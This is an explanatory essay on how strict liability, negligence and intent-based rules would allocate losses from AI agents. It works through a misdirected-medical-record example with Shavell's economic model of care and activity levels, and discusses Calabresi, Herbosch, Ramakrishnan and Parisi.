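# How strict liability shapes the design of AI agents

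## Strict liability, negligence and intent

Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it, regardless of intent or care. Under most accident law, people who accidentally injure others pay only if they were careless. Legal scholars disagree about which kind of rule should govern AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for people with little supervision and can leak information or do damage. The choice determines who bears the loss after an accident, and it affects the incentives of the companies that build and run agents to make them safe.

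Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to handle referrals. A doctor tells it to send a patient's record to a heart clinic. The hospital's directory lists two clinics with almost the same name, and the agent picks the wrong one. It sends the record, including the patient's psychiatric history, to people who have no part in the patient's care. A receptionist there talks about the record, the patient's employer finds out, and the patient loses their job.

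An intent-based rule makes a party liable only if it meant the act or knew what it was doing. The doctor meant the record to reach the right clinic. Nobody at the hospital or the company that built the agent knew the record was going elsewhere, so the patient recovers nothing from any of them.

Under negligence, a party that caused a harm pays only if it took less than due care, the level of precaution that a court requires. The patient has to show the usual elements listed in Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, which are a duty of care, a breach of it and resulting harm. The case then depends on what the hospital could reasonably have done. If the agent could easily have checked the clinic's registration number against the referral letter, a court may well hold that the hospital took less than due care. If the hospital took every precaution a court would require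 and the agent still made the mistake, the patient bears the loss.

Under strict liability, the hospital pays in both versions once the patient has proved that the mistake led to the loss. The patient does not have to identify the missing precaution, which helps someone who cannot inspect the software. But the agent's maker also contributed to the harm, so whoever adopts a strict rule has to specify whether it applies to the hospital or the maker.

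### Where strict liability came from

Lawyers usually trace modern strict liability to an English case, *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. Two mill owners had hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir. Under the site lay disused mine shafts, loosely filled with soil and rubbish. When the reservoir filled, the water broke through the shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The engineer and the contractor had been careless. The mill owners had taken no part in the work and knew of no weakness in it, but the Lords held them liable anyway. They endorsed the lower court's formula that a person who gathers something on his land that would probably cause damage if it escaped "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cranworth held the owner responsible "however careful he may have been". Lord Cairns confined the rule to a "non-natural" use of land, and an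 owner could excuse himself by showing that the escape was the victim's own fault, or perhaps an act of God.

Justice Blackburn, who wrote the formula, thought it was already settled law. He drew on cases in which one neighbour's cattle ate another's corn, or one neighbour's privy leaked into another's cellar. In his view, cattle and sewage are both harmless while their owner confines them and harmful once they escape. Blackburn was writing about land, but his description also fits a hospital's records fairly well.

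Animals are still the plainest example of strict liability. The Restatement (Third) of Torts is a summary of American common law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes to guide courts. Under its text, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, owners are strictly liable for physical harm by wild animals and by livestock that wanders onto someone else's land. The owner of an ordinary dog is strictly liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was abnormally dangerous.

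Strict liability came to cover blasting in stages. Under the older doctrine, as described in a 1981 Alabama Supreme Court opinion published on Justia, a blaster was liable without fault if the explosion threw rocks onto a neighbour's land, but was liable for vibration damage only if the neighbour proved negligence. By 1981 most states classed blasting, under certain conditions, as an "abnormally dangerous activity" and applied strict liability to the damage.

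The Restatement generalises from such cases. It treats an activity as abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is "not one of common usage". The Lewis & Clark handout gives the example of a farmer who takes every reasonable precaution when burning off straw, though such fires still escape about one time in ten. Under a negligence rule, his neighbours would bear those losses.

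The requirement that the activity be uncommon excludes many activities from strict liability. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, found in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) that courts had treated many activities as common, including running a dam, irrigating crops and setting off fireworks. Even a single gas company's activity can count as common because its pipes run everywhere. Shavell argues that the advisers to the first Restatement devised the requirement in 1938 without much basis in earlier law, and he knows of no other country that restricts strict liability this way. German courts rarely have to decide whether an activity is common, since the legislature decides where strict liability applies. Defenders of the American requirement fear that strict liability would discourage useful activities if courts applied it more widely.

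The referral agent would probably not meet this test. The Restatement's rule covers physical harm, and a misdirected record causes none by itself. If most hospitals came to use such agents, a court could also call the activity common, no matter how often records were misdirected. Strict liability for an agent's leaks would have to come from a statute or a new line of cases.

### Product liability and vicarious liability

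People often use "strict liability" to mean product liability. The two overlap, but product liability is narrower because the claimant must prove a defect. Under the Restatement's product rules, as Open Casebook's *Products Liability* sets them out, a business that sells a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes to people or property. A product that works as it should can injure someone without creating any liability.

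The Restatement recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, and liability for it is truly strict, since the seller must pay "even though all possible care was exercised". A design defect exists only if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and its omission left the product not reasonably safe. The third kind is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings.

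With design defects, a court has to weigh what the maker did against what it could reasonably have done, which *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes as close to an inquiry into due care. The older American test measured a product against what consumers expected of it. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) counts about half the states as having eliminated or restricted that test in favour of weighing risk against utility. The change is easy to miss, and Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, had to publish a correction in his newsletter Hyperdimensional after telling readers that strict liability still covered both design and manufacturing defects.

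To succeed in a product claim, the patient would have to show that the agent's maker passed over a safer design, such as one that checked registration numbers, and that the software counts as a product. Courts traditionally classed software as information or a service, as Gervais and Nay recount in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), though in recent AI cases some have begun to analyse it as a designed product. The agent's mistake is also hard to classify as a manufacturing or design defect, because every copy of the software is the same and nobody designed the agent to confuse two clinics.

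Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. The standard case is employment. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (American Law Institute, 2006) makes an employer liable for torts, meaning civil wrongs, that employees commit within the scope of their work. The rule looks strict from the employer's side, because the employer need not have done anything wrong. But an employee must have, and if the alleged wrong is carelessness, the claimant has to prove it. A hospital is therefore liable if its clerk carelessly types in the wrong clinic, but it is not vicariously liable if the clerk did everything properly and the AI agent made the error.

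On the orthodox view, an AI agent cannot itself count as an employee. The Restatement defines an agent as a person who agrees to act on someone's behalf and under that person's control, and software is not a person and does not agree to anything. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, reached the same result in July 2026. The taskforce concluded that existing law can largely cope. Because AI has no legal personality, nobody is vicariously liable for the AI itself, but employers are liable for employees who use it negligently. Gabison and Xian lean the other way for the United States. They think that as agents grow more autonomous, they resemble services more than goods, and that negligence combined with vicarious liability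 may suit them better than product law.

### What the claimant must still prove

Under strict liability, a claimant need not prove that the defendant was careless, but must still prove that they suffered harm and that the defendant's activity caused it. A pattern instruction for Illinois juries, in the Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities*, makes a blaster liable for injury "proximately caused" by the blasting, "regardless of the amount of care used". In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting*, which Open Casebook reprints, homeowners persuaded Maine's highest court to adopt strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. The parties still disputed whether the blasting had damaged the house, so the court sent that question back for further proceedings.

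The patient could run into the same difficulty. The hospital might answer that the patient lost the job because of the receptionist's gossip, or that the employer was about to dismiss the patient anyway. A careless claimant can also lose part of the award, since the Restatement reduces damages for abnormally dangerous activities in proportion to the claimant's share of responsibility.

These rules belong to civil law, in which one party compensates another. Criminal law punishes, so the defendant's state of mind usually matters a great deal. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, ranks culpability from purpose, the most serious level, through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. In *Morissette v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a conviction for stealing government property requires proof of criminal intent. A hospital that pays a patient under a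 strict civil rule is compensating a loss, and the payment does not imply guilt.

### AI agents and the people behind them

A chatbot mostly does harm when somebody acts on what it wrote, whereas an agent can do harm directly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 widely used systems, stresses this difference. It counts a system as an agent if it works with little human oversight, pursues a high-level goal by breaking it into steps, changes things in its environment through software tools, and adapts to new tasks. An agent that only handled referrals would not meet the adaptability criterion, but it would still have the properties that matter for liability, because it could send the record without anyone checking it.

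The developer builds the model or the agent, the deployer offers or runs the agent, and the user gives it a task. A third party is anyone else the agent affects. In the example, the hospital is the deployer, the doctor is the user and the patient is the third party. "Developer" often covers more than one company. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed ran on one of three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so the firm that sells an agent often built only part of it. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* describes the UK taskforce's version of the chain, which separates foundation model developers from application developers and puts data providers before both.

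Intent is hard to locate when it is spread over so many parties. Gervais and Nay observe that agents now work in settings where no individual can plausibly have intended the specific act that caused the harm. The user gives a goal, and the agent works out the steps. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make a million dollars on a retail web platform. That instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use or whether it must check back with the user along the way.

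Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that if liability depends on intent and the software has none, the use of AI may escape liability. They propose that courts either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or hold the people who design and run it to an objective standard, which judges conduct regardless of intent. They add that replacing a human agent with an artificial one should not lighten anyone's duty of care. In their view, the law protects people who meant no harm mainly to avoid frightening them out of lawful speech and action, and this reason doesn't apply to programs because they can't feel fear.

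Gervais and Nay accept much of this but don't think a program's lack of a mind settles the question of intent. Courts have long inferred intent from conduct, and they convict corporations, which have no minds either. Gervais and Nay therefore ask when the law should treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and which human or company should then be held responsible.

The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to, since people and companies pay under both. But presumed intent gives an unclear answer for the referral agent, because the answer depends on how the act is described. The agent can be said to have intended to send the record to that address, but nothing in its instructions or plan pointed towards disclosing a record to a clinic with no right to it. An objective standard avoids this problem by turning the intent-based rule into something like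 negligence.

### Harmful information flows

Not every transfer of private information is wrong. The patient wants the heart clinic to have the record, and an agent that refused to send it would be useless. This point is the basis of contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum first set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). In this theory, privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, and a flow is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) restates the theory and describes each norm by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", the condition under which the information passes, such as consent or confidence.

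The hospital may send the cardiac history, in confidence, to the clinic that the doctor named, because all five parameters of that flow fit the norms of medical care. Sending the same record to the clinic with the similar name changes only the recipient, but it is forbidden because that clinic, unlike the first, is not treating the patient. A safeguard that checked only the type of recipient would let the mistake through, since both are clinics that employ doctors.

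Norms can also be wrong or out of date, so Nissenbaum gives existing norms the benefit of the doubt but tests them against the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Doctors, for example, may need to send some records to public health officials even when a patient would rather they did not.

A harmful information flow is a transfer of information to a recipient who should not have it, either by law or by the norms under which it was shared. The definition does not depend on the sender's intent or care, so a medical record sent to the wrong clinic by mistake counts as a harmful flow even if the clinic deletes it unread. The patient may still be unable to collect compensation, because strict liability covers only damage, and courts and legislatures differ over whether exposure alone is damage.

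## How each rule affects care and the amount of use

Anyone who runs an AI agent decides how much care to take on each task and how many tasks to give it, and both decisions affect how much harm the agent does. Economists compare liability rules by working out what a self-interested party would decide under each one. Their standard model of accidents goes back to two articles. Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, proved that if courts set due care at the right level, a rational injurer takes exactly that much care. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, also let injurers choose how often to act, and found that strict liability and negligence then lead to different results.

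Shavell judges a rule by the benefits people get from their activities, minus what they spend on preventing accidents, minus the losses from those that still happen. The efficient outcome is the one with the largest total. He leaves out court costs, people's dislike of risk and the question of who deserves to bear a loss. The argument also assumes the injurer can pay what it owes, so it does not hold for a judgment-proof company.

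### Care on each task

Suppose a misdirected record costs the patient $10,000, and the hospital can run its referral agent with no safeguard, with a filter that checks the recipient against the referral letter, or with staff review of every referral. The expected harm per task is the chance of a leak times $10,000. The total cost is the cost of care plus the expected harm.

| Safeguard | Cost of care per task | Chance of a leak | Expected harm per task | Total cost per task |
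|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1 in 1,000 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Filter | $2 | 1 in 5,000 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Staff review | $7 | 1 in 20,000 | $0.50 | $7.50 |

The filter has the lowest total cost, so it is the efficient level of care. Staff review would prevent $1.50 more harm from leaks per task than the filter, but it would cost $5 more. With the filter, a loss of $2 per task remains.

Under strict liability, the hospital pays for the safeguard and for every leak, which is the total in the last column. It installs the filter because that is its cheapest option, and it compensates the patients whose records still leak. A strict rule therefore does not push the hospital towards the safest option. Shavell's 2018 article makes the same point using the example of a blasting firm. The firm builds a $1,000 safety barrier that prevents $5,000 of expected harm, but it doesn't build a second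 one that would cost another $1,000 and prevent only $500.

Suppose that, under negligence, courts treat the filter as due care. A hospital that installs it pays $2 a task and owes nothing for the leaks that remain. Without the filter, the hospital would save $2 but owe $10 in expected damages. Staff review would cost $7 and give no more legal protection than the filter, so the hospital again chooses the filter.

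Under an intent-based rule, the hospital never pays for an accidental leak, so liability gives it no reason to spend $2 on a filter, and the expected harm stays at $10 a task.

### The number of tasks

Suppose the hospital could also give the agent 10,000 minor referrals that its clerks now handle, and that this would be worth $3 a referral to the hospital. Under negligence, the hospital would pay $2 a referral for the filter and come out $10,000 ahead. Its patients could expect two leaks, which would cost them $20,000 in total, so the hospital and its patients together would be $10,000 worse off than if the clerks had kept the work. Under strict liability, the hospital would pay $4 a referral, $2 for the filter and $2 in expected damages, so it would leave the work with the clerks.

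For most other tasks, the two rules lead to the same behaviour. The hospital would run a task worth more than $4 under either rule, and one worth less than $2 under neither. The rules differ only for tasks worth between $2 and $4, a gap equal to the residual loss. If a better filter at the same price let through only one leak in a million tasks, the residual loss would be one cent, and the choice of rule would hardly affect how much the hospital used the agent.

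The result does not depend on these numbers. Let *x* be the care taken on each task and *y* the number of tasks. Let B(*y*) be the total benefit of the tasks, c(*x*) the cost of care per task and h(*x*) the expected harm per task. In a simple version of Shavell's model, the net benefit to society is

W = B(*y*) − *y* × [c(*x*) + h(*x*)]

For any number of tasks, W is highest at the level of care *x\** that minimizes c(*x*) + h(*x*). At that level, another task adds to W as long as it is worth more than c(*x\**) + h(*x\**), which is $4 in the example.

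A strictly liable injurer gets the benefit B(*y*) and pays both c(*x*) and h(*x*) on every task. Its profit therefore equals W, so the levels of care and activity that maximise its profit also maximise W.

Under negligence, with due care set at *x\**, an injurer that takes less care pays c(*x*) + h(*x*). That is at least c(*x\**) + h(*x\**), and so more than c(*x\**) alone. An injurer that takes more than due care pays c(*x*), which is also more than c(*x\**). The cheapest choice is exactly *x\**, and the injurer's profit is then

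B(*y*) − *y* × c(*x\**)

The injurer no longer pays for the harm h(*x\**), so it keeps adding tasks until the next one is worth only c(*x\**). As a result, it runs some tasks that are worth less than their total cost, c(*x\**) + h(*x\**).

When the injurer sells a service, the same thing happens through prices. In Shavell's example, every taxi driver takes due care. Under negligence, fares leave out the harm to pedestrians, so people take too many rides. Under strict liability, drivers raise fares by the expected harm and demand falls. A company that handled referrals for many hospitals would charge about $2 more per task under strict liability, and some hospitals would send it fewer tasks.

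Courts could partly make up for this by demanding more care. Shavell shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, the best due-care standard is higher than the efficient level of care, because the extra expense discourages some of the excess activity. Suppose a double filter costs $3.50 and cuts the expected harm to $1, for a total of $4.50. If courts required it, the hospital would comply, since installing the ordinary filter and paying for every leak would cost $4. The $3 referrals would go back to the clerks. But the hospital would also waste 50 cents on each of the more valuable tasks, so the higher standard would do more harm than good if there were more than 20,000 of them.

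The standard can also be too high to affect care. If courts required staff review at $7, the hospital would save money by installing the ordinary filter, losing every case and paying $4 a task in total. Shavell notes that an injurer in this position is in effect strictly liable.

### Precautions a court cannot see

Shavell remarks that the activity level matters in his model only because courts leave it out of due care. An injurer under negligence will also neglect anything else that courts leave out. In his example, a firm will invest too little in research into safety technology if the standard of due care does not cover the scale of that research.

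His 2018 article describes several reasons a court may fail to consider a precaution. The court may be unable to observe it, such as how often a driver checked the mirrors. It may not know that the precaution exists, as with a new test for blasting hazards. Or it may know too little about costs and benefits to say what the driver or firm should have done. Under negligence, a construction company might keep an old crane because a claimant would struggle to prove that it needed a newer one. Under strict liability, the company pays for any accident the crane causes, so it has a reason to replace the crane even if no claimant could prove that it should.

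Much of an agent's safety depends on choices of this kind. The developer decides how much to research why agents confuse similar names and which examples to use in training. The deployer decides how much of each record the agent can open and to whom it can send things. Suppose the hospital could limit the agent to the parts of a record that the referral needs, and that this would cost 50 cents a task and cut the expected harm from $2 to $1. If a court would look only at the filter, the hospital gains nothing under negligence by making this change. Under strict liability, the hospital makes the change because it saves $1 in expected damages.

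Research works the same way, except that its cost does not rise with use. If the developer were strictly liable for leaks, a $100,000 project that prevented another $1 of harm per task would pay for itself after 100,000 tasks. Under negligence, a developer that already met the standard of care would save nothing in damages, however many tasks its agent ran.

The problem is a matter of degree, because an injurer still has some reason, though a weaker one, to take a precaution that a court might examine. An agent's permissions usually exist as written settings, so courts could learn to examine them fairly easily. Training choices would be harder to examine, because a court would have to estimate how the agent would have behaved after different training. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881, when he discussed *Rylands v Fletcher*, that there is a limit to how finely a trial can inquire, so the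 safest course may be to "throw the risk upon the person who decides what precautions shall be taken".

Courts could in principle include the amount of use in due care. Shavell doubts that they could do it well, since they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive. An agent's logs may show how many referrals it handled, but they don't show what each one was worth to the hospital, and a court would need to know that value to separate the $3 tasks from the $30 ones. Shavell also cites the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky's observation that even a correct limit for each firm would not be enough, because too many firms would enter the industry.

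In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School thinks this contrast between care and activity is overstated for AI. He is responding to Gabriel Weil, a law professor who argued in July 2026 that negligence does not cover harm from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because no reasonable precaution would have stopped it. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the decision to release a model careless if a large risk remains. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites a judge's remark in a 1951 English case that nobody should play at a cricket ground that cannot host a match without substantial risk to others.

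Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes refuse to consider such claims. Few judges would let a jury decide whether a truck driver should have avoided a longer, prettier road. But he expects courts to show no such tolerance to a company that releases a dangerous system and then says it could not have predicted the harm. In the lawsuits he examined over dangerous model behaviour, no developer had tried that defence, and all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

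His reply works well for a single large decision, such as whether to release a model, but less well for the amount of use. Suppose the hospital's agent handles 50,000 referrals worth $20 each as well as the 10,000 worth $3. A court would rightly find its use reasonable, so the hospital would have no reason to keep the $3 referrals from the agent.

### When courts make mistakes

To decide whether due care requires the filter, a court has to know roughly what the filter costs and how many leaks it prevents. If the court wrongly believed the filter cost $12 a task, it would not require the hospital to use it. The hospital would then run the agent without the filter, and its patients would bear $10 of expected harm per task. If the court overestimated the filter's benefits or underestimated its cost, it might require too much care.

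Courts can also misjudge what the injurer did. Suppose a court has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding that the hospital's filter was not working. The hospital then faces 40 cents of expected damages per task on top of the $2. It would pay 30 cents per task for paperwork that removed all doubt, even if the paperwork prevented no leaks. Shavell credits John Calfee and Richard Craswell with showing in 1984 that, under plausible conditions, such errors lead people to take too much care.

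Under strict liability, a court must measure the harm correctly but need not know anything about the filter. Mistakes in measuring the harm can remove the hospital's incentive to take care. If courts awarded only $2,000 for a leak that cost $10,000, the filter would save the hospital $1.60 a task in damages but cost $2, so the hospital would leave it out. This is a serious risk for leaks because courts disagree over whether exposure alone counts as damage. A negligence rule also requires an accurate measure of harm, because courts use it both to set due care and to decide what a careless party pays.

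Shavell leaves proof of causation aside, and Ramakrishnan argues that this omission matters for AI. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, lets anyone run it on their own machines. Victims of a later cyberattack will struggle to prove that the attacker used that model. If people can use the model only through the developer's servers, the developer's logs may contain the proof. The developer therefore has a reason to publish the weights under either rule, even though doing so is riskier. Under negligence, Ramakrishnan argues, publishing them might itself count as careless, which would discourage it, but strict liability has no such deterrent. A deployer could likewise gain by keeping poor logs, unless courts treated missing records as evidence against it.

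### Victims who can prevent harm

The patient whose record went astray could not have checked the address. Shavell calls such accidents unilateral, because only the injurer can affect them. Other victims can help reduce the risk. Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI purchasing agent that occasionally forwards one supplier's prices to a competitor. The supplier can take care by marking its files as confidential and limit its exposure by sending fewer files.

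Under negligence, a manufacturer that takes due care owes nothing for the remaining leaks, so it uses the agent too much. The supplier bears those losses, so it has good reason to mark its files and to send only those that are worth the risk. Under strict liability, courts usually reduce or refuse damages if the claimant was careless, a defence known as contributory or comparative negligence. With this defence, the manufacturer uses the agent the right amount, and the supplier marks its files to keep its claim. But a careful supplier is fully compensated for every leak, so it has no reason to send fewer files. Without the defence, it would have no reason to mark them either, and Shavell finds that strict liability is always worse without the defence than with it.

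His 2018 article illustrates the exposure problem with a pedestrian. A walk is worth $50 to her, taking care on the way costs her $10, and the expected harm from cars is $70. If she bears her own losses, she stays home, which is efficient. If drivers compensate her for all her losses, the walk costs her only $10 and she goes.

Shavell proves that no liability rule can lead both the injurer and the victim to choose the right amount of activity if the rule depends only on the harm and on how careful each side was. Under any such rule, the injurer pays some share of the loss and the victim bears the rest. Each side chooses the right amount of activity only if it bears the whole loss, but both cannot do so, because whatever one side pays in damages the other receives. A tax can solve the problem, since the injurer then pays the state and the victim still bears the loss. Shavell suggests combining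 negligence with a tax on the injurer's activity.

Without a tax, the better rule depends on whose activity it matters more to limit. Shavell thinks this explains why courts have long applied strict liability to wild animals and other unusually dangerous activities. Keeping a tiger is unusual and endangers neighbours who are only living their normal lives. The same reasoning suggests strict liability for the referral agent, since falling ill and needing a specialist is not something the law should discourage.

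In 2018 he added two reasons why the injurer's side usually matters more. Injurers tend to have more precautions to choose from, and more complicated ones, so courts find them harder to check. And people who risk serious injury have strong reasons to be careful, whatever compensation the law provides. He concedes that the second reason fails when only property is at stake. It also applies only weakly to the supplier, whose loss is purely commercial. The case for strict liability is therefore weaker for business secrets that their owner chose to send than for medical records.

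When victims are the injurer's customers rather than strangers, the rule needed depends on what they know about the risk. If customers know how risky each seller is, Shavell finds that sellers will take the right care even without liability, because customers will avoid the dangerous ones. If customers know only the average risk, sellers need liability to make them careful, but a negligence rule is enough. If customers misjudge the average, only strict liability works, because the price then includes the risk and customers don't have to estimate it. Even strict liability fails when money cannot make up for the loss.

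*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about deployers harmed by an agent. A deployer that bears its own losses has good reason to check the agent's work, and a well-informed one would choose the better agent. But developers cannot fully inform customers about systems they cannot fully predict. Herbosch therefore favours strict liability for highly complex systems such as autonomous vehicles, with liability reduced when the deployer was careless. He would expect more care from deployers as developers gave them more information.

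In Shavell's model, this approach has a drawback for products that customers use repeatedly. If a lawnmower's maker pays for every injury to a careful owner, the owner has no reason to mow less often. Similarly, a company would have no reason to use an agent less if it paid a flat fee and could claim from the developer whenever the agent damaged the company's own files.

### Strict liability for common activities

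The Restatement reserves strict liability for activities that are dangerous and uncommon, and Shavell's 2018 article uses the model to argue that only the danger should count. If strict liability would lead a town's only blasting firm to train its staff better, it would have the same effect on that firm if fifty others also used explosives. Exempting common activities therefore gives up that gain at every firm. Shavell adds that it would be better to reverse the requirement and exempt the few people who keep poisonous snakes instead of the millions who drive.

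Shavell's main example is driving. In 2015, vehicle accidents in the United States killed 5,376 pedestrians and 818 cyclists, and drivers there are generally liable to such victims only for negligence. In France and Germany, drivers are usually strictly liable to pedestrians and cyclists who were not at fault. Shavell expects that strictly liable American drivers would text less, slow down more in car parks and drive fewer miles, and that delivery companies would combine loads. He calls these predictions plausible, but they come from the model and not from measurements of what drivers did after a change in the law.

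Shavell argues that strict liability would not discourage useful activities, because a party gives up an activity only if it is worth less than its total cost, as with the $3 referrals. This argument needs adjusting when an activity also has external benefits, which are gains to people who pay nothing for them.

On this argument, AI agents should not escape strict liability merely because most hospitals or offices use them. But Shavell still requires that the activity be dangerous, since strict liability cannot reduce a risk that due care has already removed. A residual loss of $2 a task looks small compared with the risks of blasting but is large for a task worth $3, and an agent can repeat the task thousands of times. A court might see no significant danger if it considered one referral at a time, but might see one if it considered a year's work.

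The argument also assumes that the harm one party does depends only on that party and the people it endangers, so it fits a car hitting a pedestrian better than two cars hitting each other. Shavell leaves collisions between vehicles out of his proposal because both sides often suffer harm. Two companies whose agents negotiate with each other may be more like two drivers. If each agent leaks the other company's secrets, both companies are injurers and victims, and making each strictly liable to the other leaves each with less reason to guard its own secrets.

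## Who should pay for the harm that care does not prevent

With the filter in place, the referral agent still sends one record in 5,000 to the wrong clinic, at an expected cost of $2 a task. If the law does nothing, the patient bears that loss, and Herbosch notes that leaving losses where they fall is also a policy choice. The law could instead make someone else pay: the doctor who gave the agent the task, the hospital that deployed it, the company that developed it, an insurer or the state.

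### The party that can avoid the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi proposed that losses fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. That party will then prevent the accidents that are worth preventing and pay for the rest.

The patient can do nothing about a wrong address. The doctor could check every referral before it goes out, but staff review costs more than it saves. The hospital could limit how much of each record the agent sees, which would prevent more harm than it cost. The developer's $100,000 research project could prevent $1 of harm per task. If the developer served one hospital with 60,000 referrals, the project would cost $1.67 per task and not be worth doing, but with ten such hospitals it would cost 17 cents. Neither an insurer nor the state can stop a leak, but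 an insurer can charge careless customers more, and the state can compensate victims or tax a risky activity.

Calabresi's test therefore favours the developer once it has enough customers, but the hospital can take a worthwhile precaution too. *Liability or No Liability?* (Parisi, 2023) gives a more exact version of the test. Negligence law already makes people take the precautions that courts can check, so the residual loss should go to the party whose precautions that courts cannot check do most to reduce the cost of accidents. Courts could check the hospital's permission settings more easily than the developer's research, so under this version the developer should pay the $2.

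### What prices can shift

Whom the law makes pay may matter less to the hospital and the developer than it seems. If the developer has to pay for the remaining leaks, it adds $2 a task to its price. If the hospital has to pay, the developer can charge $2 less, and the hospital sets aside that $2 for claims. Either way, the hospital is $2 worse off on each task and the developer breaks even. Both also gain from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, because they can split the saving. This is an application of the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain freely will reach an efficient arrangement no matter which of them the law holds liable.

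The theorem requires both sides to understand the risk and to be able to pay. Suppose the hospital believes the remaining leaks cost 20 cents a task. If the hospital is liable, it will not pay 50 cents more for an agent that leaks half as often, even though that agent would save it $1. If the developer is liable, the price includes the true cost of the leaks. Herbosch doubts that bargaining is reliable here, because developers cannot fully inform their customers and experiments have not adequately confirmed the theorem.

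Patients cannot bargain. They have no contract with the developer, did not choose the software and may not know that the hospital uses it. They cannot offer to pay 17 cents for the research, and if the law leaves the $2 with them, they cannot bargain to shift it to anyone else.

Herbosch bases his framework on the difference between people who chose to rely on an agent and people who did not. The first group includes a client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool and a doctor who uses an agent to read scans. The second includes the doctor's patient and a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car. Making the patient or the cyclist bear the loss would not change what they do, so Herbosch would let them claim against both the developer and the deployer.

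Herbosch would not make the deployer strictly liable, because he thinks that rule is too inflexible. The deployer's duty of care would instead rise with its knowledge of the agent, which gives the developer a reason to explain the agent's limits. In simple cases, this duty would come close to strict liability. Using an agent that matches a human would not be enough. A doctor could be careless for using an outdated agent that made fewer mistakes than most doctors but more than other agents on the market. If a hospital knew what it should have known and did everything right, but the agent still caused harm, the developer would have to pay, because Herbosch wants outsiders to bear none of the loss.

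Herbosch makes an exception for external benefits. A safer car protects other road users who pay its maker nothing, so charging the maker for all the harm may discourage a product that does more good than harm. Cutting the maker's liability would push the loss back onto victims who cannot avoid it. He therefore suggests that society pay part of the bill through compulsory insurance schemes or subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help much. However large the subsidy, a strictly liable developer would still gain by blocking any particular use that might lead to a claim. Only a subsidy aimed at specific capabilities would offset this, and he thinks legislatures are unlikely to enact one or run it well.

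### Residual liability for the manufacturer

Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi worked out a rule for robots in 2022 that puts the residual loss on the manufacturer. Parisi's 2023 article restates it and extends it to other third parties that control a risk, such as toll-road companies. In the referral case, the rule would assign the loss of a misdirected record like this:

| | Hospital careless | Hospital careful |
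|---|---|---|
| **Patient careless** | Hospital and patient share it | Patient |
| **Patient careful** | Hospital | Developer |

The developer pays in the last case even if its agent has no defect. Parisi reasons that many accidents come from design limits that more research would have overcome, which product liability does not treat as defects.

His model adds one term to the kind of sum used for the basic model. Let *w* and *z* be the activity levels of the injurer and the victim, *x* and *y* their care, and *r* the manufacturer's spending on safety. Let V be the value that each of the two gets from its activity and L the expected accident loss. The aim is to maximise

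S = V(*w*) + V(*z*) − L(*x*, *y*, *w*, *z*, *r*) − *wx* − *zy* − *r*

If the injurer and the victim are both careful, the manufacturer pays both the accident losses (L) and the cost of safety (*r*). It therefore spends on safety until another dollar would save less than a dollar of accident losses.

One of the four effects Parisi claims for the rule is that operators and victims stay as careful as they would under negligence. This holds in the example, since the hospital pays $2 with the filter and $10 without it. A patient who can claim from the developer has less reason to prove that the hospital was careless, but the developer has a strong reason to prove it and may hold the logs. Precautions that nobody can verify are more of a problem. If the hospital's directory is full of near-identical names and no court would call this careless, the hospital gains nothing by tidying it, because the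 developer pays for the mistakes.

The rule should also lead the manufacturer to invest more in safety, for the same reason that ordinary strict liability does. Whether the level of investment is the best possible depends on the market, and Parisi assumes competition. Langlais and Li (2025) modelled a monopoly that invests in making robots more autonomous. They found that the ranking of liability rules by their effect on output and autonomy depended on the size of the market, and that extensive use of strict liability never ranked first. Their model concerns investment in autonomy, so it is only indirect evidence against Parisi's claim about safety.

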